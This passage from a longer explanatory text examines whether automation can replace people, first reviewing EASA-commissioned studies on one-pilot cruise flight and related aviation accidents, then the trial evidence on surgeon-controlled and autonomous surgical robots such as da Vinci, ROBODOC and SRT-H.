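The radio operator sent and received messages in Morse code, until voice radio became clear enough for the pilots to talk to controllers themselves. The navigator worked out the aircraft's position from the stars, radio signals and estimates of speed and wind. In the 1960s and 1970s, inertial navigation, the method that now tracks coal shearers underground, began to do this continuously. The flight engineer looked after the engines, fuel, electricity, hydraulics and cabin pressure. Computers took over most of this work, and screens in front of the pilots now show faults and the steps for dealing with them.

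Automation did not have to cover every task in these three jobs, because the two pilots could take on the rest, such as speaking to controllers, checking the route and working through the checklist after a fault. The last pilot has nobody to pass the leftover tasks to. Cutting the crew from two to one is also harder than cutting it from three to two, because one of the second pilot's main tasks is to check the first, and people are poor at checking their own work.

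Airlines dropped the flight engineer only after a union dispute. In 1981 the main US pilots' union wanted a third crew member in the larger aircraft that Boeing and Airbus were about to deliver, and it threatened a national stoppage. President Reagan appointed a three-member task force led by John McLucas, a former head of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). In July it concluded that two pilots could fly the new aircraft safely and that safety did not justify adding a third person. Boeing, which had begun building its 767 with an engineer's station, then converted the aircraft to two-pilot cockpits. The Australian airline Ansett still ordered 767s with the station because its unions insisted.

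The task force had good evidence because smaller jets with two pilots had been flying alongside jets with three crew members for about fifteen years, and it could compare their accident records. No airline has a comparable record for one pilot in a large jet.

### One pilot awake in cruise

The longest passenger flights now carry three or four pilots, so that two can fly while the others sleep. Manufacturers proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other rests, an arrangement regulators call extended minimum crew operations (eMCOs). Two pilots could then cover some flights that now need three. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) assessed a version in which the autopilot stays on and one pilot flies alone for up to 150 minutes at a time. If anything unusual happens, the pilot flying wakes the other. Both pilots are at the controls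 for take-off and landing. A later step, single-pilot operations (SiPOs), would put one pilot in charge of the whole flight.

The idea came from the manufacturers. According to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's leaflet *Extended Minimum Crew Operations and Single Pilot Operations Safety Risk Assessment Framework*, the main European manufacturers were confident that they could make the arrangement safe enough. Reuters reported in June 2021 that Airbus and the airline Cathay Pacific were working towards A350 passenger flights with one pilot in cruise from 2025. No such flights had taken place by the end of that year.

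Pilots already fly alone for short periods. European guidance lets one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover before taking the controls. The proposal would roughly triple the time one pilot flies alone.

It would also save money only if the rules on working hours changed. Zon and Roelen found no sign that regulators planned to let two-pilot crews work longer days, so they expected no economic benefit for airlines. Longer days would also put new pressure on the lone pilot not to wake a colleague. If a flight depended on both pilots getting their planned rest, an interruption could leave the aircraft unable to reach its destination within legal hours.

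EASA commissioned a €930,000 study to find out whether this arrangement could match the safety of two pilots. The Dutch aerospace centre NLR led it, and the German aerospace centre DLR was among its partners. The researchers reviewed the literature, surveyed pilots and ran two simulator experiments in 2024. One examined fatigue and waking in an Airbus A320, and the other decisions and workload in an A350.

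### Waking up in an A320

People think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking, a state called sleep inertia. *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of Sleep Inertia"* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a test of its effect on flight crews. Ten crews were to fly two sessions each, one with an interrupted rest and one without. Only five crews volunteered in ten months of recruiting, so each flew once. The researchers blamed the low turnout on the timing, the lack of payment and the political sensitivity of the subject.

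The pilots arrived at three in the morning after about three and a half hours' sleep. At half past six the captain began flying alone while the first officer slept in the other seat with a mask and earplugs. Electrodes on the face recorded the sleep. Two crews completed the full two and a half hours, and their first officers slept for an average of 99 minutes. In the other three crews, the captain had to wake the first officer after 67 minutes because the destination airport had closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later.

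The crews with a newly woken pilot dealt with the fire about as fast as the others. They pushed the fire button after 1.0 minutes on average, against 0.9 for the others, and released the second extinguisher after 2.0 minutes, against 1.8. They took longer to clear the warning completely, 6.1 minutes against 2.3, but that step was not urgent, and one slow crew accounted for most of the gap.

Zon and Roelen report this as no effect of sleep inertia on performance. The finding comes from comparing three crews with two, which is too few for any statistical test. The test was also mild, because the woken pilots whose electrodes worked had been in light sleep, and the closed airport gave them a few minutes to wake up properly before the fire. The researchers measured speed, which sleep inertia generally affects less than accuracy. One of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act and left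 his captain to fight the fire alone, so the experiment is poor evidence that sleep inertia does no harm.

According to Zon and Roelen, 80 per cent of the crews reported high fatigue, meaning four of the five captains did so while flying alone. With five people, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 28 to 99 per cent. The captains had slept little and could not use coffee or sugary drinks as they normally would, so some of the fatigue would have been there anyway. No crew flew the same session with both pilots awake for comparison. Several captains believed they had briefly fallen asleep, and one said a bored, tired pilot at the controls might be a bigger problem in an emergency than the one who had just woken up.

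### Deciding alone in an A350

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the larger experiment. Nine crews each flew two scenarios in a full-motion simulator in Munich. The captain always rested while the less senior pilot flew. The captains did not sleep, because they were waiting in a briefing room or a coffee bar and knew that someone would soon call them back. After returning, they were supposed to spend fifteen minutes recovering from an imaginary sleep before touching anything or joining in decisions.

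In one scenario, a passenger fell ill on the way from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. The cabin crew called four times, reporting that the passenger was dizzy, then unconscious, then better, and finally critically ill, with the doctor on board asking for an immediate landing. The weather at Lisbon, the obvious place to land, worsened until the airport closed. Four of the nine pilots woke the captain after the first or second call. The other five waited for the last one, when they could no longer avoid diverting. Those who woke the captain early tended to report a lower workload.

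One of the pilots who waited turned towards Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. He discovered the mistake only when the captain returned and they went through the decision together, and they changed course for Faro, a few minutes further on. Zon and Roelen cite this as a sign of how vulnerable a lone pilot's decisions are. But the detailed record also describes a crew in which the returning captain first chose Lisbon and missed the closure. Both crews caught the error by discussing the decision, so the second pilot helped more through the conversation than by being a better pilot. The experiment did not include crews with both pilots present throughout, so it cannot show how often a normal crew would have made the same mistake.

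In the other scenario, one of the aircraft's two hydraulic systems overheated over the North Atlantic on the way from Munich to San Francisco, and the pilot called the captain back. The other system began to fail as the captain sat down. The pilots flying gave their mental workload before the captain could take part a median rating of 7.9 out of 10, with two rating it 10 and two rating it 0. The median in the medical scenario was 3.0. One pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot while handling the first failure and noticed only because a warning sounded.

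Niedermeier and Buch count 8 of 18 runs in which the pilot flying diverted before the captain was ready, and in 4 of those the crew later switched to a different airport. Another pilot waited, holding course for Iceland until the captain could take part, which took the aircraft further from the airports in Britain despite its instruction to land as soon as possible.

In 11 of the 18 runs, the captains started helping before the fifteen-minute recovery period was up, typically with the landing calculations. Several pilots called the rule artificial. It would be even harder to follow in a real emergency, when the captain would be sitting idle while legally responsible for the flight.

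Some problems arose even with the captain back in the seat and two pilots at work. Three crews left working thrust reversers out of their landing calculations. Without them, the aircraft needed more than 3,400 metres of runway, which ruled out every nearby airport and left London as the option, about an hour's extra flying. Niedermeier and Buch could not establish whether this was an oversight or deliberate caution.

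The pilots stressed that the A350 had made the scenario manageable, because its autopilot kept working after the double failure and its screens showed what had gone wrong. Several said the same failures would have been much harder to handle on older Airbus models. The results therefore probably understate how difficult such failures would be in most aircraft now in service.

### What an equivalent level of safety requires

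Zon and Roelen compared two-pilot and lone-pilot flying in about 25 situations, from a routine radio call to a fire. For each, they asked what the second pilot contributes and whether anything else could provide it. They could not show that lone-pilot flying was as safe as two-pilot flying in every case, and they named three main gaps.

The first gap in automation is in detecting that a pilot is no longer fit to fly. In a 1971 experiment, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was pretending to be subtly incapacitated, so a machine would have to be about as quick. Cameras can track eyelids, but sunglasses and poor light may defeat them. A system that checks for illogical inputs has little data in cruise, when a pilot may not touch the controls for a long time. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every fifteen minutes, but that is much slower than having a colleague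 in the next seat, and cargo flights have no cabin crew.

Sleep inertia is another gap, and it is hardest to overcome when the cabin loses pressure. At 35,000 feet a person without oxygen has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and in that time the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the situation and put on a mask. The third gap is the cross-check. A computer can check some predictable actions, but Zon and Roelen found no procedure or technology that could replace a colleague's check of every decision. They also note that a lone pilot cannot leave the seat, while healthy pilots go to the toilet about every two hours.

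The manufacturers gave the researchers no details of the systems they were developing, so the study judged a future way of working largely by the standards of present cockpits. A finding of "not demonstrated" also does not mean "less safe". Planned sleep might leave crews more alert for the landing, which might offset some of the losses, but Zon and Roelen could not tell whether crews would be better rested overall.

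Testing the safety of lone-pilot jets on real flights would take far too long. Suppose that two-pilot jets have one fatal accident in every five million flights. To show with 95 per cent confidence that lone-pilot flights were no worse, airlines would have to fly about fifteen million of them without a fatal accident. At 1,000 flights a day that would take 41 years. Regulators therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as simulators and the known reliability of each system, and the applicant has to fill every gap in that evidence. According to Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, European rules allow one pilot in some small aircraft, partly because a crash would kill fewer people.

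### The dispute and the decisions since

EASA concluded that nobody could yet sufficiently demonstrate that smaller crews would be as safe in present cockpits. Its rule-making now concentrates on a "smart cockpit" that lightens the workload and monitors the crew's alertness, with two pilots still on board. The agency will reconsider smaller crews only after this equipment has proved its benefit in two-pilot flying. This lets manufacturers collect evidence without putting passengers at extra risk, but it delays any saving on crews. Gilbert noted in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* that the outcome surprised few people, because the agency had already said in its January 2025 plan that cockpits would have to change. Dubois forecasts in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* that Dragonfly, Airbus's project on advanced cockpit automation, may remain at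 the research stage for some years.

The manufacturers argue that cruise is quiet and that automation already flies the aircraft, avoids other traffic and can start an emergency descent. The unions answer that the second pilot matters most on the rare flight when this automation is not enough. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" on its campaign page *Safety Starts With 2*. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* extends the campaign to cabin crew, engineers and air traffic controllers. Both sides have jobs or profits at stake. Ferraiuolo's *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (2025) describes how the research team gave up social media and conference talks because the dispute had made the subject so sensitive.

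Fatigue is an argument both for and against letting one pilot fly while the other rests. In a survey by the European Cockpit Association, a federation of pilots' unions, three in four European pilots reported microsleeps in the cockpit, according to *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines*. If tired crews already nod off, planned rest could be an improvement. But the figure also suggests that a pilot flying alone will sometimes fall asleep, with nobody in the next seat to notice.

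The most concrete decision since the study was to end an exemption for single pilots. For 40 years, the FAA had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets that it had certified for two. The exemption covered about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*) and ended on 29 September 2026 (Htin, 2026, *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*). The German report *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026) attributes the decision to fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the exemption's conditions. Because these are old designs, the decision is weak evidence about what a modern cockpit could do. It does show that a safety case can fail because people do not follow its conditions, as the captains in Munich did not follow theirs.

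Regulators remain open to automation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA is moving towards specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation, and that developers demonstrated cockpit AI systems in Cologne.

### Two accidents

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot disconnected, and two co-pilots had to fly by hand at night, at 35,000 feet, with unreliable speed readings. The captain had gone to rest about ten minutes earlier. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, so its wings no longer produced enough lift. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

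On Air France Flight 447, the speed readings were wrong for less than a minute. The French investigators' final report of 2012 found that the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, which fits Bainbridge's argument about lost practice. The stall warning was also misleading. It stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to treat as valid, and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but none of the three pilots worked out what was happening in time.

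On 4 November 2010, an engine on Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, burst a few minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments tore through the wing and damaged fuel, hydraulic and electrical systems. The crew spent about 50 minutes working through a long series of fault messages, and had to consider some of the prescribed actions carefully before carrying them out. The landing-distance program at first gave no answer. After the crew corrected the inputs, it predicted that the aircraft would stop with about 100 metres of runway to spare. They landed nearly two hours after take-off, and nobody on board was hurt.

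The crews of Air France flight 447 and Qantas flight 32 faced very different problems, though people sometimes cite the first flight as proof that pilots are the weak point and the second as proof that they are indispensable. The Qantas aircraft remained controllable, and its crew had time to think. It also happened to have five pilots in the cockpit, because two senior captains were on board for a check flight. The Air France crew had about a minute to understand the fault and respond correctly. Flight 447 shows that a second pilot, or even a third, does not guarantee a cross-check when events move that fast. Flight 32 is good evidence that people can manage a combination of failures that no checklist covers, but it doesn't show that two pilots would have managed as well as five.

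Engineers can sometimes prevent the kind of failure that a crew could not handle. Pilots in the Munich experiment said unreliable airspeed readings would be dangerous for a lone pilot, but very unlikely on an A350, which has several independent ways of calculating speed.

### What accident files leave out

Accident reports overstate how often pilots fail when they take over from a machine, because investigators write them only after something has gone badly wrong. The crew of flight 447 lost control after their Airbus lost reliable speed readings in cruise. The French investigators examined thirteen earlier flights on which the same family of aircraft had lost those readings in cruise, and all of those crews had kept control.

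Accident files can also make single-pilot flying look more dangerous than it is. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite US accident data from 1980 to 1989 that include 32 cases of incapacitated pilots on charter and similar flights. These killed 32 people, all on flights with one pilot. In 51 cases on scheduled airlines, the other pilot always landed safely. This is strong evidence for having a second pilot, but the data may leave out charter pilots who felt ill and landed in time.

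Milder cases are probably much more common than the files suggest. Complete incapacitation happens less than once in a million flight hours. In the study's survey of European pilots, respondents reported noticing a subtly impaired colleague about twice in every 1,000 hours, at least 2,000 times as often. The survey did not define subtle impairment, counted severe tiredness, and probably attracted pilots who had seen such cases, so the true rate may be much lower. Even so, crews must be correcting many small lapses that leave no record.

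Machines also save flights unnoticed. The F-16 fighter has a system that pulls it away from the ground when the pilot does not react, and the US Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots since 2014. Airline cockpits have collision and terrain warnings, and pilots who obey them rarely make the news. Accident reports therefore cannot show whether people or machines prevent more crashes. Simulators help because they record near misses caught by people as well as those caught by machines. In Munich, a warning caught the pilot who had switched off the autopilot, and a conversation caught the diversion to Lisbon.

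### Landing without a pilot

Airliners have been able to land automatically since the 1960s, but their pilots choose the runway, set up the approach and stand ready to take over. In 2020 the FAA approved a system from the avionics maker Garmin that lands some small aircraft without a pilot's help. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, or it can start automatically when the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel, distance and runway length, broadcasts its plan by radio, lands, brakes and stops the engines.

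The system's first known use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The system took over and landed the aircraft at an airport near Denver. The operator later said that the two pilots had put on oxygen masks, remained conscious, and chosen to let the system continue. The landing was a success, but it was not a rescue of passengers whose only pilot had collapsed, and one landing is little evidence of how often the system would fail.

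Regulators could approve an emergency landing system without the proof that Zon and Roelen sought, because it has to do better than an unconscious pilot, whereas a replacement for a working pilot has to match a good one. An aircraft that can land itself in an emergency may therefore still be far from able to fly with no pilot on board. The emergency system would partly close one gap in the lone-pilot proposal, since it could land the aircraft if the pilot flying collapsed and the other did not wake.

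Cargo aircraft are better suited to flying without a pilot, because they carry no passengers and can also do without the cockpit and its life support. The US Marine Corps used unmanned K-MAX helicopters in Afghanistan from 2011 to 2014 to carry supplies that would otherwise have gone by road, where convoys risked roadside bombs. Sending people was unusually dangerous there, and the military did not have to meet civil aviation rules.

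Civil projects are less advanced. In November 2023 the American company Reliable Robotics flew a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine cargo aircraft, for about twelve minutes with nobody on board while a pilot supervised from a distant control room. At the end of 2025 the company was still seeking FAA certification. In China, the state manufacturer AVIC first flew its HH-100, an unmanned aircraft designed to carry 700 kilograms, in 2024. Both aircraft are far smaller than cargo jets. They also need people on the ground, so an operator saves on wages only if one person can safely look after several aircraft, as the controllers of driverless haul trucks do. A cargo aircraft shares the sky with airliners and flies over towns, so it must still be proven safe even with no crew on board.

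## Surgery: clinical trials and laboratory demonstrations

A cargo plane can fly without a crew aboard, but every operation has a patient in the room, and nearly always a surgeon making the movements. In most of what hospitals call robotic surgery, the surgeon moves a pair of handles and a machine repeats the motion on a smaller scale. A much smaller group of robots cuts tissue without anyone operating the controls. Robots of both kinds first operated on patients in the 1990s.

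### Copying a hand, following a plan

Surgeon-controlled robots came partly out of US military research into treating wounded soldiers from a safe distance. Companies found their customers in ordinary hospitals instead, in keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery, where the surgeon works through small cuts with long instruments while watching video from a camera inside the body. In 1997 surgeons in Belgium removed a gallbladder with a prototype of the da Vinci robot, and in 2000 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared da Vinci for general keyhole surgery.

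In robotic surgery, the surgeon sits at a console a few metres from the patient. The robot filters out tremor, scales down the surgeon's movements and bends the instruments inside the body like a wrist. Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, cite the maker's figure of about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures in 2025. But hand-held instruments are still common. In a US sample of hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019, surgeons used them for three in four abdominal keyhole operations.

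Surgical robots that act alone were first used on bone. In a hip replacement, the surgeon hollows out the top of the thigh bone to hold a metal stem, traditionally by hammering in a series of rasps. ROBODOC, which began as a project of IBM and the University of California, Davis, milled the cavity by itself, first in a patient in Sacramento in November 1992. The surgeon put metal pins into the bone, took a scan and chose the position of the stem on a computer. In the operating theatre, staff clamped the bone to the robot, which located the pins and milled the planned shape while the surgeon stood by, ready to stop it.

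Bone suits this method because it keeps the shape that the scan recorded and a clamp can hold it still. The machine that cut into the Tampen Link pipeline could also follow a path fixed in advance. But bowel shifts with every breath, changes shape when an instrument touches it and can be hidden by blood, so a plan made from the previous day's scan no longer matches it when cutting begins.

Even in bone surgery, greater accuracy did not guarantee a better outcome. A German trial published by Honl and colleagues in 2003 randomly assigned 154 patients to hip replacement by hand or with the robot. The robot set the leg length and the angle of the stem more accurately, but it failed in 13 of 74 operations, which surgeons had to finish by hand. Among the 61 patients whose robotic operations were completed, 11 later dislocated the new hip, compared with 3 of the 80 patients operated on by hand.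 When surgeons reoperated, they found a torn tendon at the hip, possibly because the robot needed more room around the bone.

ROBODOC's successors still mill bone automatically, but the most widely used orthopaedic robot, Stryker's Mako, keeps the cutter in the surgeon's hand and stops it from leaving the planned area. So in orthopaedic surgery a fully automatic step came first, and most hospitals later chose shared control.

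Automation has spread from bone to some soft tissue. *Surgery 4.0* cites laser eye surgery, in which the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to hold it still, and the lasers then cut and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. The AquaBeam robot removes prostate tissue with a jet of water. The surgeon draws the outline on an ultrasound image, the robot removes the tissue inside it, and the surgeon then controls the bleeding. Gilling and colleagues (2018) compared it with the standard operation in a randomised trial of 181 men. Removing the tissue took 4 minutes instead of 27, and symptom relief after six months was at least as good. Both systems automate steps of surgery on living patients, after a person has decided exactly what to remove.

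### Trials of surgeon-controlled robots

The best evidence on surgeon-controlled robots comes from rectal cancer, where the surgeon works deep in a narrow pelvis and an instrument that bends ought to help most. When keyhole surgery becomes too difficult, the surgeon opens the abdomen. This is called conversion, and it usually means a harder recovery. The ROLARR trial randomly assigned 471 patients at 29 sites in ten countries to robotic or ordinary keyhole surgery, with conversion as the main outcome. According to *Exploring and adjusting for potential learning effects in ROLARR*, every surgeon had to perform both kinds, so the better surgeons could not all end up in one group.

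*What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?* reports that surgeons switched to open surgery in 8.1 per cent of robotic operations and 12.2 per cent of ordinary ones. With so few patients, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about ten fewer switches per hundred robotic operations to one more. Complications, bladder and sexual function, and the share of patients with cancer at the edge of the removed tissue were similar in both groups. The robotic operations cost about $1,100 more each.

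ROLARR was too small to detect a modest benefit, and some of its surgeons may still have been learning to use the robot. *Essential updates 2022–2023* describes a larger Chinese trial, REAL, which split 1,240 patients with cancer in the middle or lower rectum evenly between robotic and laparoscopic surgery. *Comparing the Oncologic and Surgical Outcomes of Laparoscopic Versus Robotic Rectal Cancer* reports that 1.7 per cent of the robotic operations were converted to open surgery, compared with 3.9 per cent of the laparoscopic ones, or one fewer for every 45 patients. The trial's main result, reported in 2025, was that cancer had returned in or near the pelvis within three years in 1.6 per cent of the robotic group and 4.0 per cent of the laparoscopic group. This is the strongest evidence so far that a surgeon-controlled robot can improve the treatment of a cancer, although the surgeons inevitably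 knew which method they were using.

Conversion rates also differed more between the two trials than between robotic and ordinary keyhole surgery within either trial. Surgeons using ordinary keyhole instruments converted 12.2 per cent of operations to open surgery in ROLARR and 3.9 per cent in REAL. The position of the tumours cannot explain this, because REAL included more difficult ones. Differences in patients and surgeons mattered more than the choice of instrument. Chinese patients are slimmer on average, which makes the operation easier, and the REAL surgeons may have been more practised.

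Other studies mostly find fewer conversions with the robot but few other differences. A Norwegian registry study, *Lower conversion rate with robotic assisted rectal resections compared with conventional laparoscopy*, counted 8 conversions in 375 robotic operations and 87 in 909 laparoscopic ones, but no other difference in outcomes. The patients weren't randomly assigned, so the robot may have been used on easier cases or by better surgeons. *Perioperative outcomes of robotic-assisted vs. conventional laparoscopy for colorectal cancer resection* pools 12 studies of rectal surgery and finds less than half as many conversions with the robot, but the same rate of complications. In *Robotic surgery in gastrointestinal cancers*, a small randomised trial covering three types of cancer operation, surgeons converted 3 of 65 robotic operations, which is too few to support a conclusion.

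Removing a gallbladder is a simpler operation, and the robot may have made its outcomes worse. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy* (Sheetz, Thumma and colleagues, 2024) reports that use of the robot for this operation grew more than thirtyfold in the United States in a decade. Recent evidence suggests that bile duct injuries, which are rare but serious, are more common with the robot. An earlier analysis of Medicare patients by the same Michigan group found rates of about 0.7 per cent with the robot and 0.2 per cent without it. Critics reply that many of the surgeons were still learning. In a white paper, the surgeons' society SAGES (2025) calls the evidence mixed and criticises inconsistent credentialing.

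All of these trials tested a better instrument, because a surgeon using a da Vinci robot still makes every decision, including where to cut and when to give up and open the abdomen. If those decisions largely determine how patients fare, the robot should help somewhat where access is difficult and little elsewhere, which is roughly what the trials found.

### Clipping and cutting without a surgeon's hands

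Surgeons remove a gallbladder in three stages. They clear the tissue around the duct that drains it and the artery that feeds it, clip and cut both, and then peel the gallbladder off the liver. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), at Johns Hopkins University and Stanford, had a da Vinci robot do the second stage without human intervention. It succeeded on all eight of the pig gallbladders they tried, which had been removed from the body.

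Axel Krieger's team used imitation learning, in which a neural network learns to reproduce recorded demonstrations. The network needs data on how the instruments moved as well as video. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, recorded with camera images and the position of every robot arm. Two research assistants with no clinical job made these recordings after a surgical resident had trained them, although Krieger told Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) that the technique lets the team watch expert surgeons.

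Hansen and colleagues divide the stage into 17 tasks. The robot grasps the gallbladder, places three clips on one tube and cuts it, then does the same on the other tube. The instrument returns to its starting position after each clip or cut, and these returns make up eight of the 17 tasks.

The system consists of two neural networks, a planner and a second network that moves the robot. They work in three steps:

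1. The planner looks at the latest camera pictures every three seconds and produces an instruction in words, such as placing the second clip on the left tube.
2. If the planner judges that something has gone wrong, it issues a correction instead, such as moving the right gripper further away.
3. The second network turns the chosen instruction and the pictures into about two seconds of movement.

The researchers also recorded demonstrations in which they deliberately put the instruments in the wrong place, such as where they would be after a missed grasp, and then recovered. In one test, the clip applier reached for both tubes at once, and the planner corrected it.

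Recovery matters because the tasks depend on one another, as in O-ring production. A robot that succeeds at each of 17 tasks 99 per cent of the time would still fail in about one operation in six. The project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), gives this compounding as a key difficulty in automating whole operations. If the robot can notice a missed clip and try again, the failures no longer compound. But the two cuts have to be right the first time, because nobody can undo a cut through the wrong tube.

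According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, the robot was nearly 41 per cent slower than the one expert surgeon the team compared it with, though it moved more smoothly. Krieger said the team ran it slowly so that they could step in. The planner was 97 per cent accurate in choosing the next step and 70 per cent accurate in making corrections.

Eight successes out of eight is a small sample. A robot that failed on three gallbladders in ten would still have about a 1 in 17 chance of getting eight right in a row. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot also coped when the researchers changed its starting position and added a dye that looked like blood, so it is less likely to have memorised one scene.

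The test conditions left out most of what makes the operation dangerous. A dead pig's gallbladder does not bleed or move with breathing, and the camera lens does not fog. People loaded the clips and changed the tools. ZME Science reports that the cameras on the robot's wrists were too bulky for the ports used in keyhole surgery. It quotes John McGrath, chair of NHS England's robotics committee, as saying that clinical use is years away.

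The missing dissection matters even more, because surgeons typically injure the bile duct by mistaking it for the gallbladder's own duct. To prevent this, they clear the tissue until both small tubes are plainly visible. For the recordings, a person did that by hand before the robot's stage began. Hansen and colleagues also left out the roughly 10 per cent of specimens with unusual anatomy, such as an artery crossing the duct. If the eight test gallbladders were prepared the same way, people had already done the step that guards against the operation's worst error.

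### Operating on living animals

Krieger's group had earlier operated on live pigs with its Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR), which stitched together the cut ends of the intestine, first through an open incision in 2016 and then by keyhole surgery in 2022. According to New Atlas, medical staff guided STAR in the later operation much more than they guided SRT-H, marking the tissue and giving the robot a plan to follow. The markers glowed in near-infrared light so that a special camera could track the bowel as it moved. ROBODOC's metal pins had served the same purpose in bone. SRT-H needed no markers or special camera, but it has not operated on a living animal.

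In 2026, Yee and colleagues, some of whom work for the Seoul company Rosota, tested a learned system on live animals. They clipped small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of removing the appendix in four live rabbits. Two general-purpose robot arms then attempted the operation, including the final cut with electric current, on four other rabbits and succeeded in three. The robot worked alone for 15 to 34 seconds each time, after the surgeon had put the instruments in place. In the fourth rabbit, a safety limit stopped one arm at the handover, and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the following week.

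The surgeon also had to press a key to tell the robot which phase came next, because the software meant to recognise approaching, lifting and cutting from the camera agreed with the surgeon only 24.6 per cent of the time. For this reason, Yee and colleagues say the system is not fully autonomous. The robot's movement worked better than its phase recognition, though one might expect movement to be harder. The recognition software had worked on demonstration video but failed with the camera used in the operation, so the problem may be too little varied data.

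### A humanoid with a surgeon inside the loop

In July 2026 *Nature* published *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026), in which a human-shaped robot, the Unitree G1, removed the gallbladders of two live pigs. People controlled the robots remotely, according to UC San Diego's announcement, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*. A senior surgeon at a console wore a headset showing the view from inside the pig and controlled every movement of the instruments. Surgeons also operate the da Vinci system remotely, but it is not human-shaped.

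The robot's humanlike body can hold instruments made for human hands and fit into an operating theatre built for people. It could therefore use existing equipment that hospitals would have to replace for other robots, possibly at a lower price. It was much less precise than da Vinci, however. When the researchers commanded the tip of an instrument to trace a circle 80 millimetres across, it strayed by about 10 millimetres. Software moving the same arms without visual feedback could not correct such errors continuously, as a surgeon watching the screen can.

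The surgeon spent 56 minutes at the controls in the first operation and 32 in the second. The team recalibrated or repositioned the robot eight times in the first and four in the second, partly because the pig's breathing and the robot's drift moved the entry points. The second operation involved minor bile spillage and some bleeding from the liver, which the team controlled. A second humanoid briefly held the camera and tissue in the first operation, but people did most of the assisting. Four team members rated the system's readiness for clinical use at 2.5 out of 5 on average.

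In a laboratory exercise that involved moving small pegs, 13 medically trained participants averaged 118 seconds with da Vinci, 560 with the humanoid and 878 by hand. The manual time is suspiciously slow, since the exercise normally has a limit of 300 seconds. Participants had about five minutes to get used to the hand-held instrument, which had a bending tip, so the humanoid's advantage over manual surgery may come largely from their unfamiliarity with that tool.

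No clip applier fitted the humanoid, so the surgeons removed one of its arms and clipped the tubes by hand, a task that SRT-H had automated. Whether a task stays with people can therefore depend on whether anyone has built the right tool for the robot. In *Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery*, Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues (2026) also found that using a humanoid as an assistant was physically feasible, but that the operator still did the thinking. They wrote that public claims that humanoids will be able to perform surgery within years lacked empirical grounding.

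### Grading autonomy

Several scales rank surgical robots from no autonomy to full autonomy. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, graded the 49 robots that the FDA cleared between 2015 and 2023. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, they graded 86 per cent at level 1, where the surgeon keeps complete control, and 6 per cent at level 3, where the robot carries out a whole task by itself while a surgeon oversees it.

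The grades depend on who assigns them. *Surgery 4.0* puts programmed bone milling at level 4 because the robot removes tissue by itself. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* defines level 4 as performing a complete procedure with minimal human intervention, so milling one cavity would not qualify. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* describes a more helpful international technical report, which separates four functions: generating options, selecting one, carrying it out and monitoring the result. A person monitored every machine in the table below, but the machines differ in who selected the next step and who carried it out.

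| Machine | Who selects the next step | Who guides the instrument | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Da Vinci | Surgeon | Surgeon | Millions of patients |
| Humanoid | Surgeon | Surgeon | Two live pigs |
| ROBODOC | Surgeon, in a plan made beforehand | Machine | Thousands of patients |
| STAR | Machine, following a plan on marked tissue | Machine | Live pigs |
| Rabbit appendix system | Surgeon, by pressing a key | Machine | Four live rabbits |
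| SRT-H | Machine | Machine | Eight pig gallbladders outside the body |

Machines have performed some surgical steps on patients since 1992, but only along paths a surgeon had set in advance. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* reports no clinical studies of autonomous surgical AI on patients. Krieger expects autonomy to begin with modest tasks, such as suction and holding tissue, and told Science Friday that the FDA had recently approved a camera that follows the operation by itself. The bedside assistant does much of this work, so machines may take over the assistant's tasks before the surgeon's.

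### Proof, consent and liability

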